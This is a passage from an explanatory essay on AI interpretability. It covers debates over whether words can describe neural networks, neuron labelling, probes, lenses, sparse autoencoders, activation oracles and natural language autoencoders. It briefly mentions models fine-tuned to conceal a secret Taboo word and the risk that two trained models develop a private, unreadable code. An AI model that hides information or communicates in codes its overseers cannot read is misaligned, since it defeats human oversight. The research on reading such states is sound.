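Smolensky also thought that ordinary concepts are inadequate for describing networks, but his claim is much weaker than Saba's. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988), he holds that a network's numerical variables stand for fine-grained features below the level of the concepts people consciously use. He concludes that a precise account of the network has to use those features, and that an account in ordinary concepts is only approximately true.

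Fodor and Pylyshyn quote Smolensky's example of coffee. We might try to isolate a network's representation of coffee by taking its representation of a can with coffee and subtracting that of a can without coffee. He expects a different result if we start with a tree or a man instead of a can.

Suppose the three subtractions give (3, 1, 0) for the can, (3, 0, 1) for the tree and (3, −1, −1) for the man. The word "coffee" describes the 3 that the lists share. If the later layers use only the first number, the word predicts their behaviour perfectly. If they use the second number, they will treat coffee in a can differently from coffee with a man, and the word "coffee" won't predict that, though the phrase "coffee in a can" might.

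On Smolensky's view, adding detail can improve a description, but if Saba is right, even a rough description is impossible. Smolensky's view also implies that the numbers have meanings, though these may be too fine-grained for everyday words.

Fodor and Pylyshyn object that approximate meanings can't support exact reasoning. For example, turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. The inference is valid only if "slower than" means the same thing each time. Similar meanings are not enough, and nobody had specified a kind of similarity that would guarantee the conclusion. This is a serious problem for a theory of reasoning, but a smaller one for describing a network approximately. If a network handles such inferences reliably for many kinds of animals and vehicles, we have reason to look for something inside it that stays the same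 from case to case. If it makes odd mistakes, an approximate description may be the right one.

### Has the field changed the subject?

Landgrebe's argument, which does not depend on composition, uses the sociologist Max Weber's distinction between four aims of science: description, explanation, interpretation and prediction. He accuses explainable AI researchers of promising explanation but delivering interpretation. Some of those he cites concede that the whole causal chain from input to output is "so far not available" and offer scores for individual pixels instead. Others define an explanation model as any interpretable approximation of the original model.

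He compares interpretation to a sermon on a biblical text. Members of a congregation with similar backgrounds may leave with a similar sense of what the text means, and researchers could measure how closely they agree. But their agreement is a fact about the congregation, not about the text. Similarly, a description of a network can mean the same thing to all its readers and still be false.

Landgrebe applies this to the practice of labelling units. Researchers had compared the activity of units in image classifiers with concepts that people had marked on photographs, and given each unit the best-matching label. Some labels were formulas such as "(water or river) and not blue". Landgrebe calls the value of such labels "merely hermeneutic", which means that they only help readers find meaning. He argues that the marked photographs cover only some concepts and that the labelled units contribute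 little to the network's output. The labels don't explain how the network works, and they don't usefully improve predictions of what it will do in a given case.

These objections are good reasons to distrust the labels, but they are empirical, so they can't prove that labelling must always fail. If a labelled unit had a large effect on the output, and its label helped people predict that effect, the objections would not apply to it.

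One of Landgrebe's examples counts against the view that interpretation is only subjective. Researchers examined heatmaps, which mark the parts of a picture that contributed to a classification, and found that a network was recognising horses by a note printed on the photographs. When the note appeared on pictures of cars, the network classified the cars as horses. Anyone told in plain English that the network relied on the note could have predicted this result, which confirmed that the explanation had correctly identified a cause of the network's classifications.

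Landgrebe would presumably reply that the sentence doesn't explain how the network classifies the next photograph, which may have no note. But his demand for near-exactness may exclude much successful engineering. He himself remarks that engineers understand the lift that keeps a plane in the air but can't model exactly how the force works.

He also gives what he considers a deeper reason, which is that networks approximate complex systems nobody can model causally, such as the weather or human conversation, and we cannot understand the approximations any better than the systems. This doesn't follow, because "Tomorrow's weather will be like today's" approximates the weather and everyone understands it. A trained network is also a fixed calculation that researchers can stop, change and run again, unlike the weather.

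### Explanations that nobody understands

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, also separate explanation from interpretation, but they conclude that neural networks are already explainable. They argue that four established accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science each apply to networks.

On one of these accounts, we explain an event by deducing it from facts and at least one law. We can explain why a steel ball rolled across a table by citing the law that magnets attract ferrous metals and the fact that somebody brought a magnet close. If we added the distance, the friction and more detailed laws of motion, the explanation would be harder to understand, but the conclusion would still follow from the premises. Erasmus and colleagues argue that, on all four accounts, added complexity may make an explanation worse but doesn't stop it from being an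 explanation.

Their main example is an 18-layer network that classifies the density of breast tissue in mammograms. In clinical use, it agreed with expert assessments 90% of the time across four categories. To explain why it put a particular image in a particular category, they would list the input values, the connections, all the weights and the rule that the network chooses the most probable category, because the classification follows from these. By this standard, the neuron with an output of 0.87 already has an explanation, because its inputs, weights and ReLU function entail 0.87.

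Complexity does affect understanding, but understanding also depends partly on the person. An engineer may understand an explanation that a radiologist doesn't. Erasmus and colleagues describe interpretation as something we do to an explanation to produce another one that is easier to understand. They see it as a relation between two explanations, whereas Landgrebe sees it as a substitute for explanation.

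Some philosophers object that an account nobody can understand isn't an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues reply that understanding something requires having an explanation of it, but having an explanation doesn't require understanding it, and people often have the explanation first. Another objection is that it's hard to call a list of weights "law-like" when it covers a single program, whereas a law of magnetism covers magnets in general. Erasmus and colleagues' causal version avoids this problem because it only has to trace how signals pass from unit to unit.

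Landgrebe claims that there can be no causal model of a network. I think a good reply is that the network's own calculation is an exact causal model of its behaviour. His objection is then only that the calculation is too big for a human mind. This human limit matters a great deal in practice, but it doesn't rule out a causal model.

The reply has a drawback, though, because a list of weights isn't a description in words. Erasmus and colleagues show how interpretation might turn one into the other. Suppose an explanation mentions a variable *v*. Someone looks into how the system was set up and replaces *v* with "radiologically white tissue", which makes the explanation easier to understand. This works because the people who set up the system knew what *v* stood for. Nobody assigned a meaning to a hidden unit, so there is nothing to look up, and the critics say that finding a phrase for it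 is impossible.

Landgrebe dismisses approximations as interpretation, while Oh defends them. On the usual view, an explanation has to be true, but people can only grasp a large network by simplifying it, and simplifications are not strictly true. Oh answers that a simplification can still provide understanding if scientists acknowledge its limits and test what it implies.

However, Oh is more concerned with understanding the phenomenon a network models than the network itself. Suppose a network predicts a disease, an attribution method highlights a gene, and laboratory experiments confirm that the gene plays a role. The scientists have learned something about the disease even if the attribution was wrong about the network. This is a reasonable defence of post-hoc methods in science, but it doesn't show that the words correctly described the network's numbers.

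### What a proof would have to show

Language has enough room for all of a network's numbers, so a proof can't rest on a shortage of words. If an activation consists of 4,000 numbers and the computer stores each in 16 bits, each number has one of 65,536 possible values. Giving every value its own English word would turn any activation into a text of 4,000 words. Anyone with the word list could rebuild the activation perfectly, but the text would be gibberish. A proof would therefore have to show that no sentence, taken in its ordinary sense, is true of anything a network represents or does. Saba's syllogism was meant to show this, but it depends on a condition for semantics that ordinary arithmetic fails and on an irreversibility that many networks don't have. The Texas feature and the note on the horse photographs are also counterexamples to its conclusion, unless "explanation" means something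 much more demanding than a true statement about a cause.

Landgrebe means something more demanding, and his version is more plausible. A text short enough to read probably couldn't give an exact account of how a large language model responds to every input. But the number of parameters doesn't prove this. A network with a billion weights, all of them zero, would give the same output for every input, and a single sentence would explain it exactly. Whether a trained network has a compact description depends on what it learned as well as its size. Landgrebe's claim is therefore best read as a prediction about large trained networks, which is probably correct if the explanation has to be both exact and complete.

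Smolensky's claim leaves the most room for work on real models. If ordinary words describe a network only approximately, researchers can measure how accurate the description is, and the accuracy may differ between parts of a model.

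## Can words be attached to the parts of a language model?

Smolensky expected ordinary words to describe a network only approximately. To find out how good the approximation is, interpretability researchers label one part of a language model at a time and check each label against what the part does. The smallest part they label is the neuron, usually one in a layer's feed-forward block, or MLP. Each of these neurons computes a single number, multiplies a fixed list of numbers by it, and adds the result to a running total called the residual stream. Later layers use that total, and the model's final step turns it into a prediction of the next token. A neuron "fires" when its number is far from zero. A label can describe which texts make a neuron fire, or how its firing changes the output.

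### Why single neurons are hard to name

The unit that Browne and Swift cite, which responded to cats and foxes but also to cars, is a famous case of polysemanticity, in which one neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. For years the leading explanation was superposition. A network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept gets a direction across many neurons, and the directions overlap. This works as long as only a few concepts occur at once.

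Suppose a layer has two neurons and three concepts to represent. Medicine has the direction (1, 0), French has (0, 1) and cooking has (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron fires for medicine and cooking, and the second for French and cooking, so neither can be named after a single concept. A text strongly about cooking might produce five times the cooking direction, (3, 4). A French medical text with a strength of 3 for medicine and 4 for French also produces (3, 4), so later layers can't distinguish the two texts. If such French medical texts are rare, the mistake adds little to the network's average error.

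On this picture, the things worth naming are directions.

### Probes and lenses

The simplest way to find a direction for a concept is a linear probe. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) gives the example of a model with three neurons, whose average activation on texts about cats is (0.8, 0, 0.35). To score a new activation, a researcher multiplies each of its numbers by the corresponding number in this average and adds the products. An activation of (0.9, 0.3, 0.4) scores 0.86, while (0.1, 0.9, 0) scores 0.08 and probably has little to do with cats. In practice, researchers usually train the probe as a classifier on texts they have sorted by whether the concept is present.

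*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) limited each probe to *k* neurons and varied *k*. If a probe works with *k* = 1, a single neuron is enough to detect the concept, but if it needs dozens, the information is spread out. A probe can only find a concept that somebody thought to look for, and its success shows that the information is present in the activation, not that the model uses it.

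The logit lens produces a ranking of tokens from an earlier layer of a language model, without needing a list of concepts. The model's last step compares the final residual stream with a stored list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and the tokens that match best become the most probable. The logit lens applies this same step to the earlier layer. On the Dallas question, it could in principle return "Texas", which attribution to the words of the prompt can't do. Early layers don't always store information in the format the last step uses, so a variant called the tuned lens first applies a learned correction to each layer.

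*No Space Like J-Space* (2026) describes a newer, related method from Anthropic called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer, the lens uses the effect that changes to the residual stream have on the model's eventual outputs, averaged across a wide variety of contexts. To check the words it assigns, the researchers replaced "France" with "China" inside the model, and the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency all changed. These lenses output single tokens, so a state that takes a phrase to describe may appear as several loosely related words.

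### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions from a large collection of activations, without being told what any of them should mean. Its encoder turns an activation *a* into a longer list *z*, in which most of the numbers should be zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation from *z*. In *BehaviorBox* (2025), which uses an SAE to compare language models, the two steps have this form:

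*z* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*a* + *b*ₑ)

*â* = *W*_d*z* + *b*_d

Each position in *z* is one feature, and the decoder weights *W*_d hold its direction. A common training objective is to minimise

‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ Σ|*z*ᵢ|

The left-hand term is the squared error of the rebuilt activation, and the other is an L1 penalty, which grows with the total activity of the features. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the error term stops the encoder from producing sparse labels that don't preserve the activation. The setting λ controls how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy.

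Suppose an SAE has already learned the three directions for medicine, French and cooking. The activation is (3, 4) and λ is 0.2.

| Medicine, French, cooking | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 3, 4, 0 | (3, 4) | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0, 0, 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 4.9 | (2.94, 3.92) | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Medicine plus French rebuilds the activation as well as cooking does, but it has a larger penalty, so the loss is lower for cooking. Cooking is therefore chosen even when the text is a French medical text rather than a recipe. The penalty also means that the loss is lowest when the strength of cooking is understated, at 4.9 instead of 5. In general, if one feature with a direction of length 1 has true strength *s*, the loss (*s* − *z*)² + λ*z* is smallest at *z* = *s* − λ/2. *Improving Sparse Decomposition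 of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) introduces a different kind of encoder to reduce the penalty's side effects.

SAEs cannot recover every concept. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that if two features always occur together in the data, no objective based only on rebuilding activations can reliably separate them without extra assumptions. SAEs also return the features they do find as numbers, so a label such as "cooking" has to come from another source.

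### Writing a label and scoring it

A single network can have hundreds of thousands of neurons, so researchers automated the labelling. An early system, MILAN (2022), described neurons in vision networks. MIT CSAIL's *Demystifying machine-learning systems* explains that MILAN collects the image regions where a neuron is most active, then picks the description with the highest pointwise mutual information with those regions. This measure compares how probable a description is for those regions with how probable it is in general. Suppose "dog" has a probability of 0.5 for one neuron's regions and 0.25 overall, a ratio of 2. "The left side of a German shepherd's ear" might have a probability of only 0.1 for those regions but 0.001 overall, a ratio of 100, so MILAN would choose it. Its developers admit that some descriptions are still too vague and that it mislabels unfamiliar concepts.

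In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI applied a similar idea to the roughly 300,000 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, an early language model. They used a later model, GPT-4, both to write the labels and to score them:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on a large body of text and keep the excerpts where a neuron fires most strongly.
2. Show these to GPT-4, with the neuron's value at each token, and ask it for a short description.
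3. Give GPT-4 the description and some excerpts without the values, and ask it to predict the value at each token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual values. A score of 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

About 1,700 labels scored at least 0.8, which Bills and colleagues took to mean that the label accounted for most of what the neuron did when it was most active. Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested a random 300 of these labels more closely in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). For each label, they had a language model list 20 words or phrases that the label covers and put each in a sentence, then checked whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large body of text for passages where the neuron fired and checked whether the label covered them.

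The neurons fired on 64% of the strings that their labels covered, but the labels covered only 50% of the strings that made the neurons fire. The harmonic mean of the two, the F1 score, was 0.56. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired at "Wednesday" but not at "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The labels still did better than chance, since the F1 score was zero when Huang and colleagues paired them with random neurons.

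The correlation scores were high because the scoring used just ten excerpts per neuron, five with very strong activations and five random. Suppose a neuron fires only at "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong, but the score drops only if "2001" appears in one of the five random excerpts. If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. Among the 300 labels, the F1 score had a slightly negative correlation (−0.1) with the original score.

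Huang and colleagues also doubt that English is precise enough to describe what a neuron does. One label reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether the neuron should fire at a question mark. More than 30% of the labels contain the vague phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium. That would remove the ambiguity, but the explanations would no longer be in words that anyone can read.

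### More careful labels

Newer systems revise a label after testing it. In *NeuronScope* (2026), one AI agent proposes broad explanations from the examples that activate a neuron most strongly, others split these explanations into simple components and sort them into groups, and another rewrites each description based on how the neuron responds. A neuron can get several labels, which suits polysemantic neurons (those that respond to more than one concept) better than one vague phrase.

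Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also had agents experiment on neurons before describing them. The researchers, from the interpretability startup Goodfire, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much more recent model than GPT-2 XL. The descriptions can be very specific, such as one for a neuron that fires at the percent sign in "the 1%" when the phrase refers to the very rich.

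They tested the descriptions in three main ways. A judge model that had read a description could tell passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This test isn't very demanding, since almost no random text mentions "the 1%". Passages about a 1% interest rate would make a harder test, closer to the one Huang and colleagues used.

The simulation test is tougher because a description fails it if it misses the occasions when the neuron's firing matters. Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, then put back values that a judge had guessed from the description alone. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the damage that such a repair could undo. But the restored neuron kept its fixed list of output numbers, so the test shows only that the description predicts when and how strongly the neuron fires, not what it does next.

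In the third test, an agent used the descriptions to write new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This shows that the descriptions identify something the neurons respond to, though perhaps not everything.

These results depend on ignoring weak activations. To justify this, Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations to zero on each run, which raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. The model's predictions therefore seem to depend mostly on the strong activations. But a small average increase in loss could still include a large increase on a few unusual prompts, which would matter to someone looking for rare, dangerous behaviour.

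### What a part does to the output

Besides studying when a part is active, researchers can apply the logit lens to a feature's or neuron's own direction to see which tokens it makes more likely. Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of features, lists the results for an SAE feature in layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The most favoured tokens include "liness", "cleaner", "se", "clean", "slate" and "linen". The feature might help the model to continue after the word "clean", as in "cleanliness", "cleanse" or "clean slate", but this doesn't explain why "ashore" is also near the top. The list alone can't show whether this interpretation is right.

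Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue that some neurons look polysemantic only because researchers label them by their inputs. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the Gospel of John. In both cases, it makes the token "John" more likely. An earlier automatic label, based on when the neuron is active, doesn't mention "John". Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

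A reading of this kind is still a prediction about the output, so testing it requires changing values inside the model. Huang and colleagues tested the GPT-2 XL labels this way. They used prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", but replaced the values of neurons labelled as year neurons with the values from a prompt about 2000. If the labels correctly describe what the neurons do, the model should answer "2001". They replaced the values of more and more neurons, starting with those whose labels had the highest scores, and for most tasks the effect was about the same as with randomly chosen neurons. Choosing neurons by labels about numbers worked better than choosing at random, but not as well as choosing neurons whose activity tracked the relevant tokens.

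This wasn't because the neurons had no influence. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked the relevant tokens accounted for 80% of the effect. But that is still hundreds of neurons, and Huang and colleagues found no task where swapping a single one changed the answer as predicted. Shone and Dunlap likewise report that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although the neurons involved mostly represent concepts related to that fact. A label for one neuron can therefore be correct about its output and explain only a sliver of the answer. (How researchers combine such slivers into an account of a whole computation is a separate matter.)

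MILAN's developers had an easier time with groups of neurons in vision networks. Switching off neurons whose descriptions matched a misleading pattern in the training data raised accuracy by 5 percent on images with that pattern. The developers also found that neurons with two very different words in their descriptions, such as "vases" and "fossils", mattered less to the network's accuracy than other neurons.

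### Do SAE features belong to the model?

SAEs are supposed to find the directions a model really uses. If they do, training one twice on the same model should give roughly the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random seed that sets an SAE's starting weights. With dictionaries of 131,000 features for one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between seeds. They found differences between seeds in three language models and with several kinds of SAE. SAEs with the L1 penalty were more stable across seeds than TopK SAEs, a newer kind that keeps only a fixed number of features active at a time.

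Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses. The individual labels can still be true. For example, one dictionary might have a feature for French recipes where another has separate features for French and for recipes, and all three labels could pass a test on new text. But nobody should take a concept's absence from a dictionary as evidence that the model doesn't represent it. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that good functional behaviour in an SAE doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

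*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) compares SAEs for ordinary language models with SAEs for models whose weights are random numbers. Automatic labels for the two kinds of model got similar scores. Even a random network turns different tokens into different activations, so an SAE can find a direction that responds to, say, the names of months. The label "names of months" would be accurate, but the regularity it describes comes from the text. A good average score is therefore not enough to show that a model has learned the concepts in its labels, and the paper recommends routinely comparing SAEs with SAEs for a random network.

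Nobody has a full list of a real model's features, so it is hard to check how many of them an SAE has found. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead tests SAEs on synthetic data built from known features. The SAEs recovered only 9% of those features. Real activations may be easier or harder than the synthetic ones, but this is a poor result on a problem that matches the method's own assumptions.

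### SAEs against simpler tools

Even an arbitrary dictionary could be useful if it helped people detect or control what a model does. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported testing whether SAE features could detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts that differed from the training examples. The features did worse than ordinary linear probes, which also need much less compute, and the team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

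Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that probes based on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) sometimes beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent improvement. SAEs at first seemed good at exposing misleading correlations and low-quality data, but simple alternatives did about as well. In a post about the work, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers suggest that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to how useful an SAE is, which would be a problem because the training objective rewards accurate reconstruction.

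These comparisons favor probes in one respect, because a probe is trained on labeled examples of the concept and an SAE is not. An SAE might still be better for finding concepts that nobody had thought to look for, which a detection benchmark can't measure.

SAEs also disappointed at steering. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether a method can make a model's answers include a chosen concept, found that simple baselines outperformed them. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut this result. With a supervised procedure for selecting and labelling features, SAEs came close to LoRA, a method that adapts a model by training a small number of extra weights. So the SAEs did contain features that steer well, and part of the earlier failure came from how people picked them. This fits what Arad and colleagues found about features that detect a word but don't promote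 it. But SAEs were meant to work without supervision, and a supervised procedure gives up some of that appeal.

### Are neurons readable after all?

Researchers moved from neurons to SAEs because neurons seemed unreadable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) now thinks this was a mistake, which he helped to make. He started the OpenAI project that labelled GPT-2 XL's neurons, and by its most generous measure only about 1.7% of them were interpretable. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's values) have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand 2–4%.

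Cammarata says the neuron for cats, foxes and cars detects a pointed shape. *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that it also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The pointed shape is a better explanation than a list of animals and vehicles because we can use it to predict how the neuron will respond to pictures that weren't on the list. Cammarata also blames the old network's design for much of the difficulty in interpreting its neurons. When he used a newer design with the same network size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none.

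He attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalisation. His example is a neuron that at first responded to the letters "iy". During training it came to respond to "diy" as well, and later to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". This history explains why the neuron responds to all three, but nobody who had only the label "iy" would predict that it fires at "do it yourself". A neuron can therefore have one job in Cammarata's sense and still need several phrases in its description.

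The main objection comes from Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind. He thinks Cammarata's essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still seem to have more than one meaning, as IBTimes UK reports in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). Cammarata himself says that the percentages depend on where one sets the thresholds. *I Can See Everything* (2026), a commentary on the debate, warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable because the models and the methods both changed. The Hindustan Times reports a fairer comparison, in which Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern tools and judged that about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons had one main meaning. Better tools seem to explain much of the improvement, although his standard for success may have changed too.

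Nanda also worries that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture, because the neuron may do something different in combination with others. Even if ninety per cent of neurons had sensible labels, those labels might not explain ninety per cent of the model's behaviour.

Other evidence for returning to neurons doesn't depend on how anyone defines a single meaning. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as SAE features, and using them doesn't require training a second network. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by their descriptions, strongest examples and J-lens readings, with no further training. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though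 usually not as well as a classifier trained on labelled examples, and steered the models about as well as trained methods.

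## Can a model be trained to translate its internal states into text?

A label for a neuron or feature summarises many texts and stays the same from one prompt to the next, but an activation belongs to one token in one text and may combine many features. Since 2024, researchers have therefore tried having a language model describe a whole activation without labelling its parts.

### Putting an activation into another prompt

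The simplest way to translate an activation into text needs no training. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) ran a model on a text and saved one activation. They then ran the model on a second prompt containing a placeholder, such as "x", and replaced the placeholder's activation at a chosen layer with the saved one. The model generated text from there. The wording of the second prompt determines what the generated text is about. "The largest city in x" gets the model to give a fact about whatever the activation represents, while a few names, each followed by a description, get the model to describe it.

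They used this to follow how Vicuna 13B, an open language model, processes the name "Diana, Princess of Wales". They took the activation at the last token, "Wales", from each of the early layers:

| Layer | What the model described |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | A country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | A country in Europe |
| 4 | A title held by queens |
| 5 | The title of the Prince of Wales's wife |
| 6 | Diana herself, with her dates and her marriage |

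The logit lens mostly fails in layers this early. Patchscopes also compared well with trained probes. It correctly named a company's chief executive from the activation for the company's name 48% of the time, while the probe did so 5% of the time. It was significantly better on six of twelve such tasks and clearly worse on one. The comparison favored Patchscopes a little, though, because half the tasks had fewer than 40 examples, which isn't much to train a probe on, and an answer counted as correct if it appeared for any choice of the layer that received the activation.

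A correct answer also doesn't show that the activation contained it. The activation for a company's name may represent only the company, and the model can then recall the chief executive in its later layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge this. Moving the activation to a new prompt guarantees only that the model can't use anything else from the original text.

Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, developed a similar method at about the same time. They put the activation where a message would normally go and ask the model to repeat or summarise the message. Language models tend to keep writing, so a description can include more than the activation represents. If the model writes "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", perhaps only "Mount Everest" came from the activation. To check, Chen and colleagues score each word by its probability with the activation minus its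 probability without it, keeping the preceding words the same. If "Everest" has a probability of 0.90 with the activation and 0.01 without it, it scores 0.89. "Attraction" might score only 0.05, with a probability of 0.80 with the activation and 0.75 without it, because "popular tourist" already makes it likely.

Researchers tested SelfIE on descriptions of events in text-based games, asking which of two states an object was in at the end. It was right 60–80% of the time, depending on the layer, which is about as good as a probe trained on 100 examples. Guessing would be right about half the time, so the method recovers some of the information but misses a good deal of it.

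### Training on questions with known answers

During normal training, a language model never receives a middle-layer activation in place of a word. LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, trains the model to answer questions about these activations. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, each training example consists of an activation, a question and an answer. To get examples with known answers, the researchers give the target model an instruction, record its activations, and have another language model write a question and answer based on the instruction. In one example, the user had asked the assistant to construct a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics. The question was how the assistant engages the user, and the answer was that it presents logical paradoxes.

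Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models on a much broader mixture of about a million examples, so that they could answer almost any question about an activation. The mixture had three parts:

- LatentQA's questions about instructions.
- Yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive.
- Requests to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the recorded activations.

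The oracle receives each activation at a placeholder in its prompt. The activation to be explained, *v*, is scaled to the length of the placeholder's own activation, *h*, and added to it. The oracle then continues from *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v*/‖*v*‖, where ‖ ‖ means length. If *h* has length 5 and *v* has length 50, *v* shrinks to length 5. This way, activations from different layers are all added at a suitable strength.

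One test used twenty versions of Google's Gemma 2 that other researchers had fine-tuned (trained further on a narrow task) to play the game Taboo. Each version gives hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without using it. When the oracle was given a model's activations and asked for the word, it was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internal states. Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracle only on the original Gemma, so it can't have learned in training which words were secret.

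This kind of training compares the oracle's answer with the correct one. The correct answer is easy to supply when it is an instruction in the prompt, but nobody can supply it when the question is about what a model has inferred, planned or concealed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see this as the main limitation of supervised methods, which have to rely on the skill carrying over from questions with known answers to questions without them.

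Predicting nearby tokens needs no human labels, since the text supplies the answers. But *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle could learn to reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer questions from that text, as someone who had only read the prompt would. The paper proposes better conversational training data, activations from several layers at once and stronger injection. According to the paper, the largest gains will probably come from a better unsupervised task.

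### Scoring a description by rebuilding the activation

Anthropic's natural language autoencoder (NLA), published in May 2026, is trained on a task of this kind. As described in the opening section, it pairs a verbalizer, which describes an activation, with a reconstructor, which rebuilds the activation from the description alone. Both start as copies of the target model, whose activations the researchers want to read. A description counts as good if the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so nobody has to know in advance what the activation represents.

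The verbalizer's prompt contains an instruction to describe a vector (a list of numbers) and a special token where the activation goes. The verbalizer writes four or five short passages, totaling fewer than 500 tokens. The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It processes the description, and a learned adjustment turns its activation at the last token into the reconstruction.

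If *h* is the original activation, *z* the description and *R*(*z*) the reconstruction, training minimises the average of

‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

over many activations, each scaled to length 1. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, which adjusts its weights so that its output for *z* moves towards *h*. This doesn't work for the verbalizer, because it chooses whole words, and a word can't become slightly larger or smaller to reduce the error.

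The verbalizer therefore learns by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more or less probable according to a reward. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and each description's reward is the negative of its reconstruction error. Suppose three descriptions lead to errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7. The average is 0.4, so training makes the first two descriptions more likely and the third less likely. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions at the same time.

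This objective doesn't require readable English, so the two models could develop a private code. In early experiments, the text in some runs became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevent this mainly with a warm start. They cut off texts at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking about" as it predicts the next token. They then train the verbalizer to produce Opus's summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. For a text on Korean history that breaks off at "Annals of the Jos", the summary notes that the name of the Joseon dynasty needs completing and that the text is written in the style of a formal chronicle.

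During reinforcement learning they also apply a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. This kind of training usually compares the model with its starting version. An odd string of tokens then increases the overall reward only if it improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty.

The summaries used for the warm start are Opus 4.5's guesses about another model's processing, made without seeing any activations, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that these guesses introduce unknown biases. The summaries' style, short paragraphs with topic headings, persists throughout training. We can therefore learn little about an activation from the form of its NLA description, and the evidence has to come from how the content changes from one activation to another.

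### How much of an activation the text preserves

The Texas example in the opening section scored the reconstruction of a single activation. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) averages over many:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) ÷ (average squared distance from the mean activation)

Suppose a layer computes two numbers and the verbalizer writes only one word, "cooking" or "law". The reconstructor rebuilds (0.9, 0.3) from "cooking" and (0.3, 0.9) from "law". The mean of the four activations below is (0.6, 0.6).

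| Text | Activation | Rebuilt | Squared error | Squared distance from mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A recipe | (1, 0) | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| A question about a recipe | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| A question about a contract | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.3, 0.9) | 0.10 | 0.04 |
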